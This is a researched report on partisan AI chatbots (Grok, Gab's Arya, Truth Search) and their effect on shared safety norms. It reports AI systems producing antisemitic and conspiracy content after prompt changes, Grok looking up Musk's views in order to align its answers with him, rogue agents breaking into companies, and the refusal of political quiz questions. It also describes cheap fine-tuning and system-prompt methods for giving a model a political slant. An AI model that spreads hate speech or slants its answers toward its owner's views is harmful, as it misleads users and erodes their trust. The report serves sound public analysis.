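# Partisan AI models and their effect on shared safety norms

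## What a politically branded AI model is, and which safety norms are shared

A politically branded AI model is a chatbot, or its underlying language model, that its maker markets or deliberately tunes to suit one political side. Most of the known examples are American and aimed at conservatives. Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI in news reports from late 2026) markets its model Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. The conservative social networks Gab and Truth Social offer chatbots named Arya and Truth Search, respectively. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have no political branding, although many conservatives regard them as liberal products.

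These products matter for AI safety because the industry's precautions are largely voluntary. Developers test powerful models for dangerous abilities, publish the results and let outsiders check them, in large part because governments, customers and rivals expect every serious developer to do so. If the public divides between left-wing and right-wing AI, people might stop expecting the same precautions from both. Those shared expectations might also survive, just as Americans who read different newspapers still expect their cars to undergo the same crash tests.

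### Slant, tuning and brand

People who complain of "biased AI" may mean any of three things, and arguments on the subject often slide from one to another.

A model can have a slant that nobody chose. Slant here means a consistent tilt in a model's answers towards one political side on a stated test, though different tests sometimes give different results for the same model. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, tested 20 chatbots in four ways and found that most lean left. Rozado does not conclude that anyone intended this. The workers who grade sample answers during training bring their own cultural norms to the task, and may also guess at what their employer wants.

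A developer can also deliberately give a model a political slant. Extra training on politically skewed text had pushed two experimental models in Rozado's sample, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, towards opposite ends of the political spectrum. Both were more partisan than any ordinary chatbot in the sample. Such training is fairly cheap.

A model's brand is what people believe about its politics based on its owner, name and advertising, regardless of its answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues had more than 10,000 Americans rate chatbots' answers to political questions. Raters perceived xAI's models as the second most left-leaning among those of the eight companies studied. xAI's Grok has changed since, and tests disagree about how much, but someone who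 chose it for its politics in early 2025 may have been relying on little more than its brand.

US regulators have begun to write rules that depend on these distinctions. Under federal guidance that Hall quotes in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, developers should not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. According to The New Republic, the Federal Trade Commission proposed in 2026 that steering a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may count as consumer fraud. Both rules seem to exclude accidental slant and probably exclude openly partisan products, so the most likely targets are mainstream developers suspected of hidden tuning.

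### Where the politics gets in

A language model starts as a *base model*, a program trained on a vast number of web pages to predict the next piece of text. It picks up some politics from those pages. Base models leaned very slightly left on three of Rozado's four measures, but landed near the centre on political quizzes, perhaps because they often answer incoherently. The cause of the lean is less clear than people tend to assume. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a test of seven chatbots by the Washington think tank, points to Reddit and Wikipedia, which by its account supply a plurality of the training text. Rozado doubts that Wikipedia, news articles and academic papers can explain much, since they make up only a minor part of the training data that open developers disclose, though the leading closed laboratories do not disclose theirs.

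The developer then fine-tunes the finished base model, first on selected examples of good answers and then on preferences. People or other AI systems compare answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Later rounds can also use ratings and choices from ordinary users. Chatbots lean further left than their base models, which suggests that fine-tuning amplifies an existing slant. Rozado says the slant may instead have been equally present in the base models but hidden by the noise in their answers. Either way, fine-tuning is a powerful way to make a model partisan. Brookings attributes Arya's conservative answers to it.

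After training, the operator can still write a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. This is by far the cheapest way to change a model's politics because it requires no retraining, and the operator can make or reverse the change in an afternoon. Hall built a small web app that first gives a neutral answer to a political question and then lets the user put the same question to a choice of ideological personas, which he made just by changing the prompt he sent to Gemini. Prompts can also reduce perceived bias, as in the Stanford study, where raters found answers less biased and of higher quality when the model was instructed to take a neutral stance.

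Finally, many chatbots search the web before they answer, and the operator may limit which outlets they can cite. This appears to be almost the only adjustment made to Truth Search. Brookings found a handful of conservative outlets in its citations and little sign of any other change, and its answers still scored left of centre. Fox News reported on studies by the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, which complain that mainstream chatbots rely on left-wing media.

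### The norms at stake

A shared safety norm is a practice that competing developers are all supposed to follow, even if they disagree about other things. The clearest example is refusing to help with serious harm. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) says few people want AI to give accurate instructions for making bioweapons. A model that did so would be dangerous whichever party its user supported.

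Another shared norm is testing before release. Developers look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and many publish a *safety framework* that sets out which risks they test for and what they will do if a model exceeds a limit. In August 2026, a few weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies, the White House finalized a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The order behind the scheme asks developers to show the government powerful new models before releasing them to the public (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

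Developers also publish what they find, usually in a *model card* or *system card*, a document released with the model that reports its tests, risks and limits. Some cards have begun to include political measurements. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall praises Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 card for reporting how even-handedly the model treats opposing views.

Finally, developers accept evaluation by outsiders. The main American evaluator is a small unit of the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its first testing agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST, the federal standards agency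 that housed the unit. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. xAI makes the best-known politically branded model, so its agreement to the same outside testing as its rivals complicates the claim that partisan AI developers abandon common standards.

The norm of publishing is weaker, and chatbot brands are not the obvious cause. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The White House had still not released its testing scheme on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November, CAISI had no permanent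 leader and had stopped publishing research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). To show that a partisan market has weakened norms, a researcher would have to separate its effect from that of the government's actions.

### One word for two jobs

"AI safety" can mean keeping a model from helping to kill people, or keeping it from saying offensive, false or discriminatory things. A 2024 Axios article describes how the term came to cover both. Researchers worried about human extinction popularised it about a decade earlier. Ethics specialists then drew attention to algorithms that misjudge people by race or sex, and after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies added "guardrails" against lies and hate speech.

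Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, compare these uses of "safety" with the older one in safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. They say the word has since spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice, and to milder ones, such as damage to a user's mood. They count human extinction among the new kinds, so neither camp can claim to be defending the original meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, consider the simplest definition, which covers any work to reduce harm from AI, and note that it fits badly with how the field tends to describe its goal, in terms of future catastrophe.

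*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes an attendee at a White House advisory meeting who feared that conservatives would come to hear "AI safety" as "woke AI" if the label covered both content moderation and bioweapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction risk, wanted separate names for separate projects. Alondra Nelson, who had led the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the term had always been broad, that the British were the ones trying to narrow it, and that both parties shared concerns such as fraud against the elderly. Musk, meanwhile, was trying to make "safety" mean removing the guardrails on speech, according to Axios.

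Developers use much the same methods to train a model to decline a racist joke and to decline a recipe for nerve gas, and they often give both jobs to the same team. A campaign against "guardrails" can therefore weaken either kind of refusal. Some critics oppose both. Dossier's opinion piece *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* argues that people who warn of extinction "provide intellectual cover for the censorship crowd".

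Governments offer a partial test of whether the damage spreads. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or disinformation (Fortune, 2025). The American changes were less clear-cut. In March 2025 new instructions to the US institute's research partners dropped both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and added a request for work on "reducing ideological bias", according to a WIRED story, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, reprinted by EMEA Tribune. Three months later, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet he also told the renamed centre to test models for risks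 in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In 2026 a NIST consortium of outside organisations dropped "safety" from its title but kept task groups on measurement and evaluation (The National, 2026).

On this evidence, the attack on "woke" safety led the government to stop using the name "safety" for its work on severe harm and, for a while, to drop that work from its instructions to researchers. The government kept testing for severe harm, and extended the testing to more developers in 2026. Private companies might behave differently because, unlike a federal laboratory, they can lose customers over a refusal.

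### Would a choice of models help?

The worry about partisan AI is nearly as old as ChatGPT. On 1 March 2023, days after reports that Musk planned a "based" rival to "woke" chatbots, Jonathan Greenblatt told CNBC that "a fragmented A.I. universe" would be bad for all users, just as fragmented social media and network news had been. Greenblatt, who heads the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, did not think this outcome was inevitable (Daniel, 2023, *'Woke' vs. 'based'*). He wanted companies to disclose their training data, who was building the systems, and how and by what standards they tested them, all before release. Most of these measures are safety norms that fragmentation may put at risk.

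Hall sees some merit in what Greenblatt fears. He told Harrison that if developers offered several models with different political outlooks, that "lowers the stakes", because no single company would seem to dictate values to everyone and people would feel less coerced. But he also asked whether it is good for people if the AI they choose for its values only tells them what they already believe.

Hall's later writing narrows the proposal. He would have users openly pick a political viewpoint from a menu, and he distrusts *quiet personalisation*, in which a model guesses a user's politics from past conversations and tailors its answers to match. Such tailoring invites sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Democrats, Republicans and independents in his survey all rated unslanted answers highest, which is some evidence that demand for partisan answers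 is limited. But he concedes that people may prefer an agreeable chatbot in the moment even if they endorse neutrality on reflection, and markets respond to what people do.

Rozado argues that if nearly all models lean the same way politically, the range of opinion in society may shrink, and the public may divide into people who treat AI as an authority and people who see it as a tool of ideological manipulation. If models' leanings vary, people may gravitate to the ones that confirm their beliefs, and polarisation may deepen. He expected variety to grow as fine-tuning became cheaper and freely available models improved. He recommends that developers aim for factual accuracy, stay neutral on lawful questions of value, and submit to independent monitoring of bias.

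*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents an economic model that complicates the echo-chamber concern. In the model, an AI's political advice is least distorted when a person's political preferences and existing beliefs agree, and most distorted when they diverge. If this holds outside the model, the most worrying case would be a user whose political preferences conflict with their beliefs about the facts, rather than a partisan whose preferences and beliefs agree.

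Hall and Greenblatt disagree largely about whether it is worse to have a common source that half the public rejects or separate sources that each half believes. Hall leans towards accepting some separation as long as it is visible, and Greenblatt does not. Their disagreement is about opinions and trust, so someone could fully accept Hall's case for offering models with different outlooks on the death penalty and still want every model to refuse the same questions about nerve gas.

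### How a divided market could weaken the norms

To get from divided opinions to weaker safety practice takes a further step, and there are at least four candidates.

A politically branded AI company that has told customers its rivals' guardrails are censorship has a reason to keep few visible guardrails of its own. Announcing a new restriction, even a sensible one on pathogens, could look like giving in to critics. But the brand depends only on how the model answers political questions. A developer can be permissive about immigration while still refusing to help with anthrax, and helping with anthrax probably wouldn't attract customers. Comparing the refusals, tests and published frameworks of branded developers with those of other developers would show whether their safety practices differ.

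Competition for users could work more slowly. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe a possible spiral: people of different parties choose different models (*political sorting*), each developer trains on feedback from its own audience, the models drift apart, and the difference attracts still more partisan audiences. They do not think the spiral is inevitable, because developers can pool or balance the feedback. Their paper is about political answers, and the argument extends to safety only if audiences reward models for refusing less as well as for agreeing with them. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel point out that a free product with advertising has to capture attention to make money, which is a reason to expect pressure of that general kind. Even without drift,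 customers who stay with a chatbot out of political loyalty may forgive a safety failure that would send other customers elsewhere.

Common evaluations need an evaluator that both sides trust, so distrust could undermine them even if every developer behaved well. Hall argues that the public will not accept bias ratings from the companies under scrutiny, and Brookings knew of no shared benchmark for political bias that could replace them. Distrust of those ratings might spread to tests for hacking or biological weapons, especially if the tester looks partisan. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from CAISI, the US AI testing agency, to the White House, according to a story in The Information that Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises. A month later the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *AP sources*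 (2026), that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Distrust is far from universal, though. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), a June letter on the Republican senator's website, calls the centre's experts a trusted resource for America's top AI developers.

Government favour is the remaining candidate. An administration that likes a developer's politics could test its models leniently, and one that dislikes them could find a safety reason to punish it. In both cases, other developers would learn that political standing counts for more than precautions. Senior officials do have feelings about particular companies. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) contrasts Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who has been open about his disdain for Anthropic, with Treasury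 Secretary Scott Bessent, whom one source called "the more reasonable actor". But not every intervention fits the pattern. The administration asked American developers to withhold unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The request covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so it looks more like a wish for control than a grudge. Different treatment of two developers with similar test results would be evidence of favouritism, but outsiders will find that very hard to check while the government publishes neither its testing scheme nor the results.

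## Arya and Truth Search: chatbots from conservative social networks

Rozado, the researcher who tested 20 chatbots for the Manhattan Institute, made an early attempt to create a deliberately conservative chatbot. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT 15 political quizzes, and its answers scored as left-leaning on 14 of them. He then set out to build a chatbot with the opposite leaning, which he "half-jokingly" named RightWingGPT (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT*, 2023).

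*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) describes the method. Rozado fine-tuned Davinci, an OpenAI language model closely related to ChatGPT, through OpenAI's service for developers. For training material, he selected by hand 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and 224 longer answers on political subjects, modelled partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He then used a second OpenAI model to reword this material and produce more examples. The final set had 5,282 prompt-answer pairs, according to a write-up by Rozado that a user quoted on the Scanalyst forum. The computing cost less than $300.

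RightWingGPT scored right of centre on quizzes that Rozado had kept out of its training. He had trained it largely on answers to similar quizzes, which makes the result less impressive, but people he invited to a private demonstration also agreed that its political answers leaned right. Rozado never released it to the public because he couldn't afford to host it. A model is cheap to tune but expensive to serve to large numbers of people, which is probably one reason small political chatbots run on bigger companies' technology.

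This kind of fine-tuning works on more than one model. Rozado later built a left-wing and a right-wing version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $2,000 in total, training one on text from The New Yorker and the other on text from National Review, according to the University of Notre Dame's *How Chatbots became Political*. In USC Viterbi's *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?*, researchers who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 describe such models as "vulnerable to ideological manipulation". Another team shifted models to the right with posts from Truth Social and to the left with political discussions from Reddit, according to Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024).

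### Two ways to build a conservative chatbot

Gab is a far-right social network whose founder, Andrew Torba, calls himself a Christian nationalist. Its users wanted their own chatbot before Gab had one. The Daily Dot reports that ChatGPT annoyed conservatives by, for example, declining to write a positive poem about Donald Trump, on the grounds that it avoided partisan content, and then writing one about Joe Biden. Gab AI launched in early 2024 with more than 100 personas, including Adolf Hitler, according to *Gab AI*, an article by Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, which campaigns against antisemitism. Arya is Gab AI's own model. After Grok produced antisemitic posts, Torba boasted in an email to Gab's users that no other model reliably landed on the right of the political compass.

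Gab has not explained how it made Arya conservative. Brookings attributed this to fine-tuning, and Blue Square suspects that instructions to the model also contribute. Blue Square's account is inconsistent, because it says Gab trained the model on posts from its social network but later says there is no public information about the training.

Trump Media, the company that owns Truth Social, instead built its search tool on technology from Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine. It announced a public test of the tool, Truth Search AI, in August 2025 (Trump Media, 2025). Tools of this kind first find relevant web pages. A language model then writes an answer using those pages and what it learned in training, and adds links to the pages. Perplexity lets its business customers restrict which sites the tool can use.

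On launch day, a reporter asked Truth Search and Perplexity's public website the same seven questions, including whether Trump lost the 2020 election and whether the new "Naked Gun" film was any good. The answers were mostly similar, but the two tools shared no sources, according to Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025). Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in every Truth Search answer. Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social would be responsible for any limit on sources. Trump Media's announcement had not mentioned any limits, and the company did not reply to Axios' questions.

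### The Brookings test

In 2025, Brookings compared the two products with five mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok) using two quizzes designed for people. In the Political Compass Test, respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements on subjects from globalisation to abortion, and receive separate economic and social scores. The Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions and sorts people into groups along a single line, from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

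The researchers asked each question in a new chat and had the chatbot answer it three times. They told the chatbot to pick from the listed answers, and if it refused, they repeated the instruction up to five times. They then entered its most frequent answer into the quiz, or the middle one if all three differed. They took the wording from an earlier study by Rozado, so they could also look for changes over time.

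The mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered, with no sign of a general move towards the Trump administration's views. Gemini refused throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 usually answered and added context about the debate, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released during the study, refused far more often. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did choose an option, but explained that the choice was arbitrary.

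Grok was the exception among the mainstream products. Its Political Compass score had moved noticeably to the right since earlier testing, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings considers fine-tuning the most likely cause of the shift. It interprets the mismatch between the quizzes as a sign that it is hard to change a model's politics by correcting particular answers.

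Arya scored as the most conservative model on both the economic and social scales, and as a "faith and flag conservative" in Pew's typology. Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both parties 50 or didn't answer. But Arya's answers varied between runs on 34 of the 80 questions that Brookings counted, and it sometimes gave three different answers to the same question. It also garbled some answers, turning "Strongly agree" into "ly agreeStrong". These problems look like the result of rough tuning, although Brookings doesn't give a cause. A Washington Post test in June 2026 even found that Arya leaned left more often than not, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

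Truth Search scored left of centre on both Political Compass scales, and Pew's quiz classed it as "outsider left". The conservative articles it cited often had little to do with the question. When the researchers asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited only one article about public broadcasting. Others covered the Chinese Communist Party and Trump at the United Nations.

Brookings acknowledges several weaknesses in this method. The quizzes oversimplify political beliefs, people rarely ask chatbots to fill them in, and single questions don't show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation. Reducing three answers to one also hides inconsistency that may mean a model has no stable political views. This last weakness matters most for Arya, because its answers varied a lot despite its label of "faith and flag conservative."

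### Changing the sources or changing the model

The Truth Search result makes sense because a news article about Trump at the United Nations doesn't answer quiz questions about the model's preferences. The model has to rely on its training, which Truth Social doesn't seem to have changed. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so Arya could give a conservative answer without being given a conservative article.

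A narrow set of sources might still matter a great deal for news. A model can't have learned about this week's events in training, so it relies almost entirely on the articles it finds. When a reporter asked Truth Search for the latest on the Iran war in spring 2026, all ten of its sources were from Fox News, according to CJR's *Going Nuclear* (2026). Ten stories from one outlet can slant an answer through what they leave out, and neither quiz would detect that. Axios' questions were mostly about settled facts, so the similar answers it got don't rule out this kind of slant.

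Truth Search has a conservative brand, but the opinions it gives lean left. Someone who picks it for conservative views may get left-of-centre ones with links to Fox News underneath. Academics had already used Truth Social posts to make a model more conservative, so Trump Media had suitable training material available.

Dennis Petri, who studies religious freedom, turned down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, he says he shares some conservative views but doesn't want a machine that agrees with him. He calls a worldview that anyone can install with a system prompt "a costume". Arya's makers probably did more than write a prompt, but its inconsistency suggests they didn't succeed very well in giving it a conservative worldview.

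### Suppliers and users

Gab sells access to competitors' models in the same app as Arya. In the app's undated listing in Apple's app store, Gab lists GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, and says its software picks the best model for each request. One reviewer there recommends Arya to people who don't want a lecture, and says anyone who prefers a left-leaning conversation can use the app's other models. Gab doesn't say in the listing whose base model Arya uses.

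Trump Media depends on Perplexity, although its interim chief executive, Kevin McGurn, said on the *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that the company should be "uncancelable" and control its own technology and infrastructure. Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since Trump Media (2026) reported about $2.1 billion in financial assets at the end of March, though only $0.9 million in revenue for the quarter. McGurn also said the company was discussing selling a fast feed of Truth Social posts to developers of large language models. If those sales go ahead, posts from a conservative network could end up in mainstream chatbots.

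Neither company seems to publish user numbers for its chatbot, but both companies' social networks are small. Truth Social's website had 22.5 million visits in March 2026, compared with 4.4 billion for X, according to figures in CJR. Gab had an estimated 100,000 active users in 2022, according to Surf Wiki's *Gab (social network)*, a weak source that copies a Wikipedia article.

Arya's widest exposure has probably come on X, where users have been able to tag it for a reply since 12 July 2025. Blue Square counted more than 56,000 replies in the first few weeks, by which time users had tagged Grok in over 44 million posts since March. The Antisemitism Research Center calls Gab AI a fringe tool but says Torba's claims of rising popularity may be partly true.

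Both products were still running in the first half of 2026. Truth Search kept crashing when CJR's reporter tried it that spring, and Arya was available for the Washington Post's test in June. Their status at the end of the year is less certain, especially that of Truth Search. In August, Trump Media dropped several side businesses to concentrate on Truth Social, according to the Associated Press' *As Trump Media scraps some businesses, it's doubling down on Truth Social* (2026). Neither McGurn nor the finance chief mentioned Truth Search in their prepared remarks to investors that month, although the new focus might have helped an AI search tool on the site.

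### What happens to the supplier's safeguards

A small company that rents a model also gets some of the supplier's safeguards. The supplier has already trained the model to refuse certain requests, and it can monitor how customers use the model and cut off those who break the rules. OpenAI once required developers to register their applications, but it replaced that requirement with automated and manual monitoring in November 2022, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2025). A politically branded product could therefore reach the public without OpenAI approving it first.

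OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them to manipulate people or undermine participation in civic life, and this applies to everyone who builds on them. But OpenAI promises easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", and openness about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, only in its own consumer products such as ChatGPT. It makes neither promise to people who use GPT through Gab's app.

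The supplier has much less control over an open model, such as Llama or DeepSeek, because customers can download it and run it on their own computers. The supplier can't monitor conversations with the model or withdraw it afterwards. Fine-tuning may also weaken refusals that the customer didn't mean to change. If Arya runs on an open model, Gab alone decides which safeguards to keep.

In the Brookings tests, Truth Search refused two of the Political Compass questions in two of their three runs, while Arya readily rated one party far above the other. Truth Search seems to have kept some inherited reluctance to take sides despite the change of sources. The contrast fits the difference in how the companies built the two products, but it concerns political caution and is little evidence of how either handles dangerous requests.

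Arya lacks the usual restraints on hate speech. Blue Square collected replies in which the chatbot disputed the Holocaust's death toll and claimed that Jews control the media. The group infers that Gab either skipped or overrode standard precautions, such as filtering and *red teaming* (deliberate attempts before release to make a model misbehave). That is plausible for hate speech, but Arya might still refuse to help someone make a nerve agent, since a developer can remove one kind of refusal and keep another. There appears to be no public audit of Arya or Truth Search for that kind of danger.

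Neither company appears to have published a safety framework or a model card for its chatbot. Gab AI's app listing links to a privacy policy and Apple's standard terms of use. A model card from the supplier of the underlying model is only a partial substitute, because it reports tests of the model as the supplier released it. Those tests may still be a fair guide to Truth Search, which seems to use its model unmodified. For Arya, they would be out of date as soon as Gab fine-tuned the model, and outsiders don't know which model card applies.

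## Grok: a leading model sold as an alternative to "woke" AI

Gab and Trump Media depend at least partly on other companies' models, while xAI trains its own models, which compete with the leading ones. In the company's tests, Grok 4.7 beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on legal tasks and chip design but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Grok also answers questions on Musk's social network X and in Tesla cars, which gives it a far larger audience than Arya or Truth Search. If political branding does weaken a developer's precautions, the consequences would be most serious with Grok.

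### From a complaint to a product

Musk helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He began attacking ChatGPT's politics within weeks of its release. "The danger of training AI to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly," he tweeted in December 2022, as The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* recounts. When a conservative journalist posted that ChatGPT would not condone a racial slur even to save millions of people from a nuclear bomb, Musk replied "Concerning". By the end of February 2023 he was promoting "BasedAI" ("based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who is offended). The Information had by then reported that he was approaching researchers about a new laboratory.

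Musk's complaint was partly about safety. He argued that rewarding a model for polite answers when the true ones are offensive trains it to deceive, and that a deceptive model gets more dangerous as it gets more capable. Someone on the left could accept that argument. But it applies only where ChatGPT's answers are false. It doesn't cover whether to utter a slur to stop a bomb, because that is a moral question with no agreed answer.

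Musk founded xAI in March 2023. A month later he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he planned a "maximum truth-seeking AI" called TruthGPT. xAI released the chatbot that November under the name Grok, and advertised a "rebellious streak" and a willingness to answer "spicy" questions that other systems reject.

In December 2023, Rozado gave the first version of Grok the Political Compass Test and found that, contrary to its advertising, it was left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT. Musk promised "immediate action" to bring it closer to neutral, and xAI has adjusted Grok's politics on and off since then.

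xAI kept selling Grok as the chatbot with fewer restrictions. Grok 3, released in February 2025, included an "Unhinged Mode" for deliberately offensive answers, according to Fortune (2025). By 2026 the marketing was more conventional. In August, xAI promoted Grok 4.6 as the equal of leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Zac Hall (2026) wrote in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* that the company seemed to be repairing Grok's reputation. For Grok 4.7 in September, Deutscher reports, xAI advertised low costs and record scores at blocking dangerous requests in biology and hacking. xAI built its brand on attacking rivals' guardrails, but it is evidently able to advertise its own, at least when it wants business customers.

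### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

xAI's troubles with political instructions became public in February 2025, when users found a line in Grok 3's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, blamed a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", a remark quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The company removed the line. Babuschkin had only just dealt with a rather different embarrassment, a reply in which Grok said that both Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty.

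At about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt for the Grok account on X. For several hours, people who tagged the account in posts about the streaming service HBO Max or cuts to Medicaid got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that white South Africans, especially farmers, are being deliberately exterminated. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted the idea, and a month earlier Grok had replied that no trustworthy source supported his claim.

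xAI called the edit unauthorised. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy, according to the statement that IT-Online quotes. Whoever made it had got around the process for reviewing prompt changes, and Neowin notes that xAI did not name the person. Nor did the company publish the offending text. Grok told users that its instructions required it to treat the genocide as real, but chatbots often invent explanations of their own behaviour, so this is weak evidence of what the instruction contained.

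Within days, Grok's replies also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. When The Decoder (2025) reported on those replies, xAI had not said whether the same edit had caused them.

### The Hitler posts of July 2025

In June 2025 a user complained that Grok was too progressive, because it had answered that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly" than left-wing violence. Musk agreed, accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and vowed to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

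On Sunday 6 July xAI changed Grok's system prompt, telling it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The new prompt also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Users soon noticed the difference. According to Fortune (2025), Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" in one reply and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

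Two days later the replies became much worse. Grok recommended Hitler to deal with "anti-white hate", called itself "MechaHitler" after a video-game villain, and treated a Jewish-sounding surname as grounds for suspicion. X deleted many of the posts, and by that evening the account had stopped replying in text.

Many people blamed the line about political incorrectness, but xAI blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to the company's statement, reprinted by the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, the update changed code, separate from the language model itself, that fed instructions to the X account. It accidentally brought back old instructions that told Grok to be "maximally based", not to fear offending the politically correct, and to match the tone and language of the users it was answering. The faulty code ran for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team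 apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the apology, which said the code left the account "susceptible to existing X user posts; including when such posts contained extremist views".

The timing supports xAI's explanation. The line about political incorrectness had been in place for more than a day before the update, and Grok's answers in that period were partisan but not Nazi. xAI put the line back on 15 July, and no comparable outburst seems to have followed. So the old instructions were probably the trigger, perhaps in combination with the new ones. Although xAI ran the old instructions by accident, it had deliberately written them to ask for a "maximally based" chatbot, for much the same purpose as the new ones.

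### Correcting answers overnight

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts. On 10 July a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. It answered "societal polarization fueled by misinformation and disinformation", in the text quoted by the Latin Times. Musk apologised on X for "this idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The Daily Beast observed that it wasn't clear which answer he would have preferred, since he had previously named declining birth rates, Democratic state judges and empathy as the greatest threats.

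Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, according to WBUR (2025). On 11 July xAI had also told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". That wording has nothing to do with birth rates, so xAI may have made another, unpublicised change, or Grok may have stopped relying on the official reports behind its first answer and found Musk's opinion instead.

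There is some evidence for the last possibility. Grok 4 often searched for Musk's opinions before answering. AFP confirmed this by asking Grok whether people should colonise Mars and reading the reasoning it displayed (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025). According to xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. If so, Musk's views could reach Grok's answers without anyone writing them into the prompt.

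The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how The New York Times tested the effect of Grok's system prompts in an analysis published in September 2025. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, through xAI's interface for software developers. They added the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates to recreate earlier versions of the chatbot.

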